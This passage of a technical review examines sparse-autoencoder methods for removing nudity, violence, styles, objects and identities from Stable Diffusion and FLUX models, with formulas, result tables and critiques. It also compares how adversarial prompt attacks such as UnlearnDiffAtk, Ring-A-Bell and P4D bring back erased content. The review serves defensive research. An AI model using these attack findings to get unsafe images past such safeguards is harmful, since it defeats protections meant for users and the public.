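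If feature C responds equally strongly to cats and dogs and to nothing else, its average on the other prompts is only 4/19, or 0.21, because UnlearnCanvas has 19 objects besides cats. C therefore gets the highest score in the table. The score filters out features that many concepts share, but not a feature that the target shares with one similar concept.

Before ranking the features, Cywiński and Deja discard dead ones and those active more often than 99 percent of the rest. They then take a fixed number of top-scoring features at each timestep. One feature is enough for each style, but they choose the number separately for each object, from one for cats to 30 for trees. In another version of their paper, they select all features that score above a percentile. In the published version, they use the percentile only to show that high scores are rare and almost all features score close to zero.

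### What the selected features respond to

Cywiński and Deja tested whether the features could identify objects. They took the activations from the prediction the model makes without the prompt, so the features could respond to the emerging image but not directly to the words. A nearest-neighbour classifier then labelled each example from the five most similar ones. Using 40 selected features, two per object, it was highly accurate at most timesteps.

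Forty randomly chosen features also did much better than the 5 percent expected from guessing, so many features contain information about an object, not just the selected ones. The result for the selected features may be somewhat inflated, because the activations came from the same data that Cywiński and Deja used to choose those features.

When the researchers mapped the activations onto the pictures, style features were active on the style's characteristic patterns, and object features were active on the object. They also asked GPT-4o to describe the regions where a feature was active. Its descriptions included rabbits' faces and ears, tree branches and the vertical flow of waterfalls. Many object features thus seem to represent visible parts rather than whole objects.

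However, a feature that detects a concept may not help produce it. For styles, Cywiński and Deja tested this by giving the model an empty prompt and adding the direction of the style's top-scoring feature to the model's activations at every step. The chosen style appeared in sample pictures for five styles, including Picasso's.

### Reversing a feature

During generation, SAeUron encodes every activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ and changes the strength $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ of each selected feature according to this rule:

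$$f_i'(\mathbf{x}) = \begin{cases}\gamma_c\,\mu(i,t,D_c)\,f_i(\mathbf{x}) & \text{if } f_i(\mathbf{x}) > \mu(i,t,D)\\ f_i(\mathbf{x}) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The multiplier $\gamma_c$ is negative. The average in the first line covers only prompts with the concept, while the average in the condition covers the whole contrast set $D$. Unselected features keep their strengths.

Take feature A again, with an average of 4 on cat prompts and 1 on the rest. If each of the 20 objects has the same number of prompts, A's average over the whole set is $(4 + 19 \times 1)/20 = 1.15$. At an image position where A has a strength of 1, nothing happens. Where it has a strength of 5, a multiplier of −1 gives

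$$-1 \times 4 \times 5 = -20$$

Setting the feature to zero would have subtracted 5 units of its direction from the activation vector, but the rule subtracts 25. The paper describes the multiplier as normalised by the average activation, but the formula multiplies by that average instead of dividing by it, so features with large activations receive disproportionately strong edits. If all of A's activations were twice as large, the result would be −80 rather than the −40 that proportional scaling would give.

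After decoding, SAeUron adds back the SAE's reconstruction error. The complete edit is therefore

$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{x} + \sum_{i \in F_c}\left(f_i'(\mathbf{x})-f_i(\mathbf{x})\right)\mathbf{d}_i$$

where $F_c$ is the set of selected features and $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. If no selected feature passes its threshold, the vector comes out unchanged, even though the SAE can't reproduce it exactly. The disadvantage is that the suppression also can't touch any part of the concept that lies in the reconstruction error, which is almost a fifth of the variance.

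The rule depends on what appears in the picture rather than on the wording of the prompt. This should help with implicit prompts, because the rule reverses a selected feature whenever it becomes active, even if the prompt doesn't name the concept. The rule will also alter a harmless picture wherever the same feature is active.

Cywiński and Deja varied the number of features and the multiplier for three objects (cats, dogs and towers). These are some of their average UA scores:

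| Features selected | Multiplier 0 | Multiplier −5 | Multiplier −15 | Multiplier −30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 5.7 | 22.0 | 51.7 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 71.7 | 72.7 | 73.3 |
| 30 | 7.7 | 91.7 | 80.0 | 78.7 |

The SAeUron paper concludes that its method works over a broad range of settings, which is true of negative multipliers once enough features are selected. A multiplier of 0, which switches the selected features off wherever they pass the threshold, removes almost nothing. Even with 30 features switched off, the classifier still recognised the object in 92 percent of the pictures. The other features, the reconstruction error and the other blocks of the U-Net evidently contain enough information to draw the object.

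SAeUron removes an object by pushing the activations far in the direction opposite to the selected feature, rather than by taking out the object's contribution. A strong enough push can remove an object that doesn't depend on that feature. For the UnlearnCanvas objects, Cywiński and Deja use multipliers between −5 and −30. Edits of this size visibly degrade the images, and Cassano and colleagues report artefacts in 57 percent of SAeUron's pictures.

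### Results on styles and objects

SAeUron's strongest competitor on UnlearnCanvas is SalUn, which fine-tunes only the weights that matter most for the unwanted concept. The table shows the published results and those from a later run of SAeUron by Cassano and colleagues.

| Test | UA | IRA | CRA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Styles, SAeUron | 95.80 | 99.10 | 99.40 | 98.10 |
| Styles, SalUn | 86.26 | 90.39 | 95.08 | 90.58 |
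| Objects, SAeUron | 78.82 | 95.47 | 95.58 | 89.96 |
| Objects, SalUn | 86.91 | 96.35 | 99.59 | 94.28 |
| Objects, SAeUron, run by Cassano and colleagues | 87.16 | 85.57 | 74.14 | 82.29 |

SAeUron is clearly better than SalUn at removing styles, but SalUn does better on all three scores for objects. SAeUron comes first overall in the published paper (94.03 against 92.43) because its lead on styles is larger than its deficit on objects. The object results are probably the better guide to removing unsafe content, since nudity and weapons occupy particular parts of a picture, while a style covers all of it.

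The object results are also less reliable than the style results. The version of the paper that uses the percentile threshold gives object results of 84.23, 90.05 and 76.78 percent. Their average, 83.69, is much closer to the results of Cassano and colleagues than to the published ones. The style results in that version (96.76, 98.70 and 98.10) differ far less from the published ones. The reported slowdown also varies, from about 10 percent in one version to 1.92 percent in the published text.

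The largest disagreement is in CRA, which here measures how well styles survive. The settings may have differed, and so may the treatment of the reconstruction error, which does not appear in Cassano and colleagues' formula for SAeUron. Whatever the cause, SAeUron's collateral suppression when removing objects varies greatly with its setup.

One SAE can remove many styles at once, because each removal only adds a feature to the list to suppress. Cywiński and Deja removed 49 of the 50 styles together and still obtained an IRA of 96.67 percent for the remaining one, averaged over three random choices of the style to keep. When six styles were removed one after another, the competing methods damaged the remaining concepts more with each removal.

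### Cats, dogs and rabbits

An IRA of 95.47 percent suggests that SAeUron hardly affects other objects. The appendix of the published paper breaks the score down by object, and for some removals the loss is nearly total:

| Removed object | Removed object still recognised | Worst-affected other objects |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 0.6% | Dogs 0.0%, rabbits 3.0% |
| Dogs | 0.0% | Cats 4.2% |
| Rabbits | 0.2% | Cats 0.0%, fish 12.6%, frogs 51.0% |
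| Fish | 2.6% | Rabbits 4.6%, frogs 10.6% |

Removing cats therefore also removed dogs and rabbits, as far as the classifier could tell. The average for the 19 remaining objects was still 87.5 percent because the other 17 were almost unaffected, so the average alone does not reveal how badly dogs and rabbits were affected.

Cywiński and Deja traced the damage between cats and dogs to a single shared feature, which responds to the heads of both animals. Their score selects it for both concepts during the first ten of the 100 denoising steps used in this test. In later steps, the features selected for one animal are mostly inactive on the other. Since they remove cats with one feature per step, the shared feature would make up the entire edit in those first ten steps. This is the situation of feature C in the example above. SAEs have an advantage over fine-tuning here because they let researchers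 locate the cause precisely, whereas fine-tuning spreads the change over many weights.

Shared heads don't obviously explain why removing fish also removes rabbits, since the two look nothing alike. The multiplier for fish is −30, the strongest the paper uses, so part of the damage may come from the strength of the edit. We can't predict all the losses from resemblance to the target.

The same breakdown shows that some objects hardly disappear. After SAeUron was used to remove humans, the classifier still recognised them in 91.4 percent of the pictures, compared with 73 percent for statues and 67.2 percent for trees. Cywiński and Deja attribute the result for humans to the complexity of the class. A person can appear in a picture in far more ways than a jellyfish, which SAeUron removed completely.

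### Nudity

For nudity, Cywiński and Deja trained a new SAE on block up.1.1 of Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used data from 30,000 randomly chosen MS-COCO captions and added the prompts "naked man" and "naked woman" so that the SAE would learn relevant features. For localisation, they selected features that were strongly active on these two prompts and inactive on a subset of the captions.

The part of this contrast set that contains the concept is entirely explicit. Unlike ConceptPrune's matched pairs, the two parts differ in much more than nudity, because the set compares a naked person with street scenes, meals and animals. A feature that responds to a lone figure or bare arms could score well simply because few of the captions produce either.

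On the I2P benchmark, SAeUron reduced the number of NudeNet detections from 743 to 18, at a confidence threshold of 0.6. The remaining detections include seven armpits, four female breasts and three buttocks. The next-best method in the table, AdvUn, left 28. SAeUron lowered the CLIP score on MS-COCO captions from 31.34 to 30.89, while AdvUn lowered it to 28.14. SAeUron's FID was 14.37, compared with 14.04 for the unmodified model.

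Detections fell from 743 to 18, so at most 18 of those remaining can come from implicit prompts. Unless I2P's implicit prompts produced very little nudity to begin with, the features found with the word "naked" must also be active in many pictures whose prompts don't contain it. Some of the reduction may also come from pictures that the suppression ruined.

The FID and CLIP scores are weaker evidence that harmless content is preserved. Cywiński and Deja chose features that were inactive on MS-COCO captions, then measured quality on other captions from the same collection, where suppressing those features could hardly reduce quality much.

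### Violence and other broad concepts

SAeUron was far less successful with the rest of I2P. Cywiński and Deja tested it on six kinds of inappropriate content. The overall share of pictures that the Q16 classifier flagged as inappropriate fell only from 46.9 to 44.6 percent. The share was 31.1 percent with ESD-x, a version of ESD that fine-tunes only the cross-attention layers, and 28.2 percent with Safe Latent Diffusion.

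SAeUron made the result slightly worse in three of the six categories. The share rose for violence (46.3 to 46.9 percent), hate (44.2 to 45.4) and harassment (37.5 to 40.7). It fell for self-harm (47.9 to 41.6), shocking content (59.5 to 53.9) and illegal activity (40.0 to 36.3).

Cywiński and Deja explain this by what the features represent. An SAE trained on the activations of the image network learns visual elements such as a cat's ears or whiskers. Nudity and blood each consist of a limited set of such elements. Hate and harassment have no single appearance, and a violent picture may show a fistfight, a burning building or a frightened face. GPT-4o's descriptions of the features fit this explanation, since most of them name a body part or a texture. The explanation also implies that we can infer little from the result for nudity about how well SAeUron would remove a category of harm that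 people define by its meaning.

### Adversarial prompts

Cywiński and Deja claim in the published paper's abstract that SAeUron, unlike other methods, reduces the risk that an adversarial attack will bring unwanted content back. The main text reports a minimal loss of unlearning accuracy under the UnlearnDiffAtk attack. When Cassano and colleagues later ran the same attack on SAeUron, unlearning accuracy fell from 83.7 to 34.2 percent.

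The two results most likely concern different concepts, which would explain why they seem to contradict each other. Cassano and colleagues attacked only the removal of UnlearnCanvas objects. The main text of the original paper doesn't specify which concepts its result covers, but an appendix reports the attack on objects as an additional test, which suggests that the main result is for styles. The later test confirms the drop on objects that Cywiński and Deja reported in that appendix but left out of their headline claim.

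What the drop means is harder to settle. Cywiński and Deja attribute it to the classifier's forced choice of a label, and a rough calculation makes this plausible. The attack makes up to 40 attempts per prompt and succeeds as soon as one picture receives the label of the removed object. If the classifier picked one of its 20 labels completely at random each time, the chance of never hitting the right one would be

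$$0.95^{40} \approx 0.13$$

so accuracy would fall to about 13 percent without a single object returning. Real labels are neither uniform nor independent, but a fall to 34.2 percent is well within what guessing could produce.

The nearly constant CLIP similarity also suggests that the objects did not return, but it is an average, so the object could still have returned in some of the pictures. Cassano and colleagues report only the classifier's accuracy under attack, which doesn't show whether the classifier was guessing or the objects really returned.

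Cywiński and Deja tested nudity removal on 143 prompts that make the unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 generate nudity. With SAeUron, the model generated nudity for none of them before the attack and for two (1.4 percent) after it. The attack succeeded on 76.1 percent of the prompts against ESD, 74.6 percent against MACE and 11.3 percent against SalUn. EraseDiff, another fine-tuning method, came close to SAeUron at 2.1 percent.

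An unrecognisable picture can count as a successful attack in the object test but not in the nudity test, where the detector has to find a body. This difference in scoring may explain part of the gap between the two results. The later test by Cassano and colleagues didn't include an attack on nudity, so it neither supports nor contradicts the 1.4 percent figure.

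## Concept Steerers, Interpret-then-Deactivate and SNCE: sparse features in the text encoder

SAeUron can reverse a feature only after the image network has begun to generate the concept. In *Concept Steerers*, Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025) placed the SAE in the text encoder to edit the prompt before it reached the image network. Three later systems also work in the text encoder, but they choose their features differently, and some edit only prompts in which those features are active.

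The text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 12 layers and represents every prompt as 77 vectors of 768 numbers each, padding short prompts to 77 tokens. An SAE in one of the later layers processes those 77 vectors once per picture, whereas SAeUron's SAE processes 256 vectors at each of 50 steps. Features in the text encoder have no position in the picture, so a map of their activations shows which words they respond to.

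Researchers give several reasons for applying SAEs to the text encoder. *A Single Neuron Works* (He, Weng and colleagues, 2025) points out that the random starting noise doesn't affect the encoded prompt. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (Tian, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the prompt largely determines what a picture depicts, while even a small change to the U-Net can have unexpected effects over 50 denoising steps. Kim and Ghadiyaram add that many image models share a handful of text encoders, so one SAE could serve several models.

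The disadvantage is that the SAE does not process the image. If a prompt doesn't mention nudity but the image network adds it because of an association in its weights, the relevant text feature may stay inactive.

### Subtracting a concept from every prompt

To remove a concept, Kim and Ghadiyaram write a second prompt that describes it. For nudity, this is a list of nine explicit words and phrases. They run the list through the text encoder to get $\mathbf{x}_C$, encode that with the SAE and add the decoded result to the user's prompt $\mathbf{x}$:

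$$\mathbf{x}_{\mathrm{steered}} = \mathbf{x} + W_{\mathrm{dec}}\left(\lambda\,\mathrm{ENC}(\mathbf{x}_C)\right)$$

A negative $\lambda$ removes the concept and a positive one adds it. The second term doesn't contain $\mathbf{x}$, so every prompt receives the same shift, even if it is unrelated to nudity. The method also has no contrast set, so if the word list activates a general feature for the human body, the edit subtracts that too.

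The edit is not really sparse either. Kim and Ghadiyaram trained the SAE to keep 32 features per vector, but they switch off the TopK rule when steering because it discarded information they needed. They subtract something close to a scaled copy of the SAE's reconstruction of the concept prompt. They found that the simpler edit of subtracting the concept prompt's original vector worked less well, but they support this only with sample pictures.

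The table gives the percentage of pictures in which NudeNet detected nudity. Negative prompting, which uses no SAE, replaces the empty prompt in the model's second prediction with a description of the unwanted content.

| Prompts | Unmodified model | Negative prompting | MACE | Concept Steerers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 17.8 | 0.74 | 1.51 | 0.36 |
| Ring-A-Bell | 88.10 | 31.68 | 0.70 | 7.02 |
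| MMA-Diffusion | 95.70 | 44.44 | 0.50 | 6.00 |
| P4D | 98.70 | 24.00 | 2.72 | 1.99 |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 69.70 | 7.80 | 2.82 | 2.11 |

On I2P, the SAE improves on negative prompting by about 18 pictures out of 4,703, and Kim and Ghadiyaram had trained it on those same prompts. It makes a much larger difference on the adversarial prompts, which were not in its training data. Kim and Ghadiyaram claim the best average robustness across the four adversarial sets, at 4.28 percent, but their table gives MACE a lower figure of 1.68 percent. MACE follows harmless prompts less closely, though, with a CLIP score of 28.7 compared with 30.8 for Concept Steerers and 31.3 for the unmodified model.

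The edit adds little time. Generating a picture took 3.16 seconds with it, compared with 3.02 without it and 15.62 with TraSCE, a competing method that computes gradients during generation. In a study with 22 volunteers and 50 harmless pictures, 44.7 percent of choices favoured the steered version and 44.9 percent the original. The volunteers judged only how good the pictures looked, not whether they still matched their prompts.

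Violence was harder to remove. With "violence, blood" as the concept prompt, the Q16 classifier still flagged 43.7 percent of the images generated from 750 adversarial prompts. The rate was 83.9 percent with the SAE at layer 8 instead of layer 10.

### Excluding shared features

Tian and colleagues choose features more selectively in their system, Interpret-then-Deactivate (ItD). A concept such as a celebrity's name may consist of several tokens. For each SAE feature, they take its highest activation on any of those tokens, and they keep a fixed number of features with the highest values. They then delete every feature that also belongs to a concept on a list of things to retain:

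$$\hat{F}_{\mathrm{target}} = F_{\mathrm{target}} \setminus \bigcup_{r \in \mathrm{retain}} F_{r}$$

"Nudity" and "person", for example, both activate features related to the human body, so ItD does not deactivate those features. ItD excludes a feature from deactivation if it matches even one retained concept. If dogs were on the list of retained concepts, ItD would therefore have excluded the feature for cats' and dogs' heads that SAeUron selected when removing cats. The rule does not protect harmless concepts that are missing from the list.

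ItD multiplies the strengths of the remaining features by a negative number. In sample pictures, −2 was enough to remove celebrities and styles, and −4 removed nudity. Because decoding the result would add the SAE's reconstruction error even to harmless prompts, Tian and colleagues also use the SAE to decide which prompts to edit.

The method measures the squared distance between the original vector and the edited reconstruction. For a harmless prompt, this distance is the SAE's ordinary reconstruction error. If a selected feature has a strength of 5 and the multiplier is −4, its strength becomes −20. The vector then moves 25 units along that feature's direction, which adds about 625 to the squared distance if the direction has length 1. Prompts whose distance is below a threshold keep their original vectors. The paper's formula leaves it unclear which side of the threshold triggers the edit,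 but stronger multipliers made the classifier more accurate, which is consistent with editing the prompts above it.

This works very well for names. After ItD removed 50 celebrities, a face classifier recognised none of them but still recognised 100 other celebrities in 89 percent of their pictures. Those pictures were practically identical to the unmodified model's. However, the 100 names were on the retain list, so this test doesn't measure the effect on unlisted people. A better test used 10,000 real user prompts that Tian and colleagues had not used for training. The FID between the edited and original models' pictures was only 0.91, compared with 11.10 for MACE.

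ItD reduced the NudeNet count for nudity on I2P from 743 to 18, the same total as SAeUron's. But ten of the 18 detections were male genitalia, compared with seven for the unmodified model. Numbers this small may include false detections, but one of the most explicit categories did not improve despite the lower total. The CLIP score on everyday captions also fell, from 31.02 to 30.42, although it had stayed at 31.02 when ItD removed celebrities or styles. Unedited captions can't lower the score, so ItD must have edited many harmless ones. Nudity is evidently harder to separate from ordinary descriptions of people than a name is.

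### One feature in the text encoder

He et al. make the strongest claim about localisation, which is that a single SAE feature can control whether the model generates harmful content. They call this feature a neuron and their method Single Neuron-based Concept Erasure (SNCE).

The contrast set has 100 pairs of prompts for each concept, all written by a language model. The two prompts in a pair are nearly identical, as in ConceptPrune's set. One pair removes the word "naked" from a description of a classical statue in a museum, so the method treats nude sculpture as part of the concept to remove.

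For each feature $i$, He and colleagues count the token positions at which it is active and multiply the count by its average strength:

$$f_i = \sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}(z_{ij}>0), \qquad s_i = f_i \times \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} z_{ij}$$

$z_{ij}$ is the normalised activation of the feature at position $j$, and $N$ is the total number of positions. The average includes positions where the feature is inactive, so frequency enters the score twice. If $m_i$ is the average strength at active positions only, the score equals $f_i^2 m_i / N$. Over 1,000 positions, a feature active 100 times with a strength of 0.5 scores 5, while a feature active 50 times with a strength of 1 scores 2.5, although their total activation is the same.

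SNCE then discards every feature that is active anywhere in the reference prompts and ranks the rest by score. OrthoEraser later reused this score, and PEAK uses a similar product of strength and frequency. To remove the concept, SNCE takes the selected feature's strength on a list of explicit words, multiplies it by a constant (0.8 for nudity on I2P) and subtracts that amount of the feature's direction from every prompt. Like Concept Steerers, it makes the same edit whatever the prompt contains.

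The paper's best result, a fall from 646 detections to 17, required 20 features. One feature left 25. Splitting the counts by body part makes the single feature look better than the totals suggest:

| Features subtracted | Breasts, genitalia and buttocks | Feet, bellies and armpits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 304 | 342 | 646 |
| 1 | 7 | 18 | 25 |
| 20 | 8 | 9 | 17 |

The other 19 features reduced only the detections of feet, bellies and armpits. For the more explicit body parts, one feature was enough.

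But that feature is in the text encoder. "Naked", "nude" and "topless" have similar meanings, and He and colleagues trained the SAE partly on I2P and on other prompts that scored high for unsafe content. The SAE unsurprisingly learned a feature for what these words have in common. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the image network represents nudity. In that network, switching off even 30 of SAeUron's features barely affected the object they were meant to remove.

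The result also doesn't show that the feature was active in the prompts that originally produced nudity, because SNCE subtracts the direction even where the feature's strength is zero. Subtracting it there pushes the prompt towards the opposite of nudity, which may work much like a negative prompt. He and colleagues don't report how often the feature was active on I2P, or what happens if they subtract the raw vector of the word "nude" instead.

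SNCE's edit is less precise than the phrase "single neuron" suggests. When it edited one feature, the FID between its pictures and the original model's on everyday captions was 15.85. This was the best result in the paper's table, but the FID would be near zero if the pictures had hardly changed.

Text-side features have an advantage with violence. On the violent prompts in I2P, SNCE reduced the share of pictures that Q16 flagged from 40.1 to 17.7 percent, whereas SAeUron left it slightly higher than before. One likely reason is that a single word covers all these pictures, however different they look. RECE and ESD did slightly better than SNCE, at 14.2 and 16.7 percent. SNCE also needed a stronger setting for violence than for nudity, and He and colleagues report no quality scores at that setting.

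### Removing one face and keeping similar ones

In *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning*, Shivam, Adjeroh and colleagues (2026) make the size of the edit depend on the prompt. They want to stop a model from drawing one public figure, such as Barack Obama, without changing how it draws similar people, such as Joe Biden.

They trained an SAE on layer 9 of the text encoder with 4,000 prompts about 100 celebrities. The prompts that name the target form the forget set, and all the others form the retain set. They select 48 features that are more active on the forget set, giving preference to those whose activations vary little from prompt to prompt. At each token position $t$, the difference between the two sets' average activations, $\boldsymbol{\mu}^f_t-\boldsymbol{\mu}^r_t$, gives a direction towards the target. They scale this to length 1 and call it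 $\hat{\mathbf{d}}_t$. The edit first measures how far the prompt's features $\mathbf{z}_t$ lie in that direction and then removes that amount:

$$\alpha_t = \max\left((\mathbf{z}_t-\boldsymbol{\mu}^r_t)\cdot\hat{\mathbf{d}}_t,\ 0\right), \qquad \mathbf{z}'_t = \mathbf{z}_t - s\,\alpha_t\,\hat{\mathbf{d}}_t$$

The strength $s$ lies between 0 and 1. At full strength, the edit moves the token back to the retain set's average along this direction, but never past it. If the token is already on that side, $\alpha_t$ is zero and the token doesn't change. The system decodes only the change and adds it to the original vector, so the SAE's reconstruction error doesn't affect the prompt.

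A small example compares the four editing rules. Suppose a token has two features, one for nudity and one for people, and the list of explicit words activates them with strengths of 4 and 2. The last three systems select only the nudity feature, and its average on the retain set is 0. The table gives the strengths of the two features after each edit:

| Rule | Explicit prompt (6, 5) | Implicit prompt (1, 5) | Harmless prompt (0, 5) |
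|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Steerers, λ = −0.5 | (4, 4) | (−1, 4) | (−2, 4) |
| SNCE, coefficient 0.8 | (2.8, 5) | (−2.2, 5) | (−3.2, 5) |
| ItD, multiplier −4 | (−24, 5) | (−4, 5) | (0, 5) |
| Counterfactual Feature Steering, s = 1 | (0, 5) | (0, 5) | (0, 5) |

Concept Steerers and SNCE change the harmless prompt, while the other two do not. ItD's classifier might also leave the implicit prompt unedited, because the edit changes it by a squared distance of only 25, compared with 900 for the explicit prompt.

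Shivam and colleagues tested eight identities, each with four similar people and nine generic prompts. They measured how much the CLIP score fell, as a share of its original value, with every method at full strength:

| Method | Fall for the target | Fall for similar people and generic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual Feature Steering | 30.6% | 1.1% |
| Concept Steerers | 47.9% | 44.7% |
| SAeUron | 45.0% | 25.5% |
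| ESD | 39.4% | 13.2% |
| UCE | 23.5% | 3.7% |

At this strength, Concept Steerers damaged the other prompts almost as much as the target. But full strength means something different for each method. With Concept Steerers at its best setting, the gap between the two columns was 27.9 points, close to the 29.6 points for Counterfactual Feature Steering.

The difference is clearer for faces. Shivam and colleagues used a face-recognition network to compare pictures before and after the edit. The average similarity was 0.16 for the target and 0.76 for similar people. The network found no face in 20.8 percent of the target's pictures, so some removals may have damaged the face instead of replacing it with another person's.

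They also applied the same edit directly to the encoder's vectors, without the SAE. This removed the target slightly better but preserved the faces of similar people less well, with a similarity of 0.72 compared with 0.85 when the edit used SAE features.

The features also responded to some indirect descriptions. The phrase "CEO of Tesla" produced 63 percent of the signal that Elon Musk's name did, even though the contrast set was built around the names. This is encouraging for implicit prompts, but a job title identifies a person much more clearly than an artist's name implies nudity.

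For nudity, Shivam and colleagues trained a separate SAE on the I2P prompts. The share of I2P pictures with nudity fell from 17.8 to 0.47 percent. On the MMA-Diffusion prompts, the share was still 17.5 percent, worse than ESD's 12.7 percent. Kim and Ghadiyaram report 6 percent for Concept Steerers on the same set, and their figures for ESD and the unmodified model match those of Shivam and colleagues. Adversarial prompts often consist of meaningless fragments that may hardly activate the selected features. An edit scaled to those activations would then do little, while a fixed subtraction would still apply in full.

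### Does the image network still contain the concept?

Jiang and colleagues object that Concept Steerers and ItD "merely disrupt text-concept associations". They argue that the visual representation of the concept remains, so adversarial prompts can recover it. They don't include SNCE in this criticism, but the criticism applies equally to SNCE, which also applies its SAE to the text encoder.

The first half of the objection is true by design, because none of these systems changes the image network. Kim and Ghadiyaram acknowledge that their method doesn't use the information in the model's visual activations. The second half needs evidence, but Jiang and colleagues cite only earlier work on attacks, and their I2P comparison includes none of the text-side systems.

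The systems' own robustness figures are difficult to interpret. These are the success rates reported under the name UnlearnDiffAtk in two of the papers:

| Method | Kim and Ghadiyaram | Tian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 15.5% | 76.1% |
| UCE | 9.9% | 79.6% |
| MACE | 2.8% | 66.9% |
| Concept Steerers | 2.1% | not tested |
| ItD | not tested | 12.6% |

Kim and Ghadiyaram used a fixed list of 142 prompts, while Tian and colleagues ran the attack itself, which normally optimises each prompt against the protected model. MACE looks almost immune to the fixed list but fails two times out of three against the attack, so the 2.1 percent for Concept Steerers on the fixed list is weak evidence of how well it would resist an attack designed to defeat it.

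ItD's 12.6 percent is the best evidence against the objection. The next-best method in that table, AdvUn at 21.1 percent, also works on the text encoder, by fine-tuning it. ESD, UCE and MACE, which all change the image network, did much worse. Every text prompt passes through the text encoder, so an edit there can block many wordings at once. Still, ItD's result may be too favourable. Its classifier switches abruptly between editing and not editing, which gives a gradient-based attack little useful information, and a different kind of attack might succeed more often.

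SNCE provides some evidence for the objection. It reduced the success rate of the Ring-A-Bell prompts from 83.1 to 6.3 percent, but the P4D prompts still produced nudity 42.6 percent of the time, even though they had been optimised against other protected models, not SNCE. The 42.6 percent figure can't be compared with the 2 percent that Kim and Ghadiyaram report for P4D, because ESD scores 63.3 percent in one paper and 9.3 percent in the other.

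Methods that work outside the text encoder can also remove concepts incompletely. *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* describes how a new token, learned from a few example pictures, can often bring back concepts that other methods have erased. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) cites research that recovered erased concepts by choosing particular starting noise rather than a particular prompt. An SAE in the text encoder has no access to that noise and finishes its edit before the concept begins to appear in the picture. SAeUron's features might still respond once it does.

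## SafeDIG and prompts that do not name the unsafe content

Most of the methods described so far find their neurons or features with explicit prompts. Few researchers have directly tested whether those features also represent the content that implicit prompts produce.

### What an explicit contrast set can miss

A method that compares explicit prompts with neutral ones selects the features that best separate the two groups. In the text encoder, those features may represent the explicit wording, which implicit prompts don't contain.

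In the image network, the selected features may represent only the most typical pictures. Suppose nine in ten pictures generated from the prompt "naked woman" are photographs and the tenth is a painting. One feature responds only to bare skin in photographs, with a strength of 5, and another responds just as strongly but only to bare skin in paintings. Their averages over these pictures are 4.5 and 0.5, so a method that keeps only the feature with the highest average would choose the photographic one. If a painter's name produces nude paintings in 80 percent of cases and nude photographs in the rest, the method misses the paintings.

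The neutral half of the contrast set can also cause errors. *DTVI* (Tan, Wang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a prompt for a woman in Renaissance style, which may produce a nude portrait although it doesn't mention nudity. If the neutral group includes such prompts, a feature for painted nudes is active in both groups, which lowers its score in the comparison.

The table lists the prompts that different methods use for localisation. It includes *Concept Acupuncturist* (Xiahou, Qin and colleagues, 2026), which uses SAE features to fine-tune one block of the image network so that it omits a concept.

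| Method | Prompts with the concept | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| ConceptPrune | "a photo of a naked woman" and similar | The same prompts without "naked" |
| Attribution by Nguyen and colleagues | "naked" | An empty prompt |
| SAeUron | "naked man", "naked woman" | Everyday captions |
| Concept Steerers | Nine explicit words and phrases | Nothing |
| Interpret-then-Deactivate | The words for the concept | A list of concepts to retain |
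| SNCE | 100 explicit descriptions | Nearly identical harmless descriptions |
| PEAK, by Jiang and colleagues | Explicit descriptions | Nearly identical harmless descriptions |
| Concept Acupuncturist, by Xiahou and colleagues | Prompts containing the concept | Not applicable or not specified here |

All of these prompts name the content or consist of words for it.

### Evidence that explicit prompts are often enough

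The I2P results suggest that implicit prompts are a smaller problem than the table implies. SAeUron and ConceptPrune both relied on explicit prompts, yet each cut nudity on I2P by more than 90 percent. Their edits must also work on many implicit prompts, unless those prompts produced almost none of the nudity in the first place.

Visual features could plausibly work on prompts that do not name the unsafe content, because the image network represents a body in much the same way whatever the wording. SAeUron's features could identify objects even in activations computed without the prompt.

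The papers report only totals for the benchmark, and a broad feature could also explain the reductions. Suppressing bare skin in general would work on many implicit prompts but would also damage harmless pictures. A narrower feature would spare those pictures but miss more of the implicit prompts.

### SafeDIG's pairs of prompts

*Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses harmful content from the I2P benchmark instead of a short list of explicit words. Its system, SafeDIG, learns from six of the benchmark's categories (self-harm, hate, illegal activity, shocking content, violence and harassment) and then adapts to the seventh, sexual content. Xue, Wang and colleagues tested SafeDIG on two diffusion transformers, FLUX.1 Dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large.

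For each harmful prompt, Xue and colleagues write a safe counterpart with the same subject, scene and style. If they can identify the unsafe phrase, they replace it with a harmless one. Otherwise, they rewrite the prompt cautiously. They discard the pair if the new prompt is still unsafe, introduces another kind of harm or changes the rest of the scene. The training data for the SAE is the difference between the two activations:

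$$\mathbf{a} = \mathbf{a}^{\mathrm{safe}} - \mathbf{a}^{\mathrm{harmful}}$$

This contrast set probably covers implicit prompts better than the word "naked" does, but implicit prompts are the hardest to pair because they often contain no unsafe phrase to replace. The rules for discarding pairs are also based only on the text. The two detectors that Xue and colleagues use flag only about a quarter of the pictures that unmodified FLUX.1 generates from I2P prompts, so many of the "harmful" activations may come from harmless pictures. They describe the difference as an empirical signal, not a perfectly isolated direction for safety.

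### Where SafeDIG intervenes

SafeDIG considers three kinds of position. The text encoder represents only the prompt. FLUX.1's double-stream blocks keep text and image in separate sets of vectors, which exchange information through attention. The later single-stream blocks, which are close to the final output, process both as one sequence.

Before training any SAEs, a procedure called the router ranks each combination of a position $\ell$ and an editing rule $o$:

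$$R(\ell,o) = \alpha S_{\mathrm{sem}} + \rho S_{\mathrm{bind}} + \eta S_{\mathrm{stab}} - \xi C$$

$S_{\mathrm{sem}}$ measures how closely the activation differences match the text embedding of the harmful category, and $S_{\mathrm{bind}}$ measures how closely they match the image's own vectors. $S_{\mathrm{stab}}$ is high when the edit varies little between prompts and timesteps, and $C$ is a cost that includes running time. The Greek letters are weights that add up to 1.

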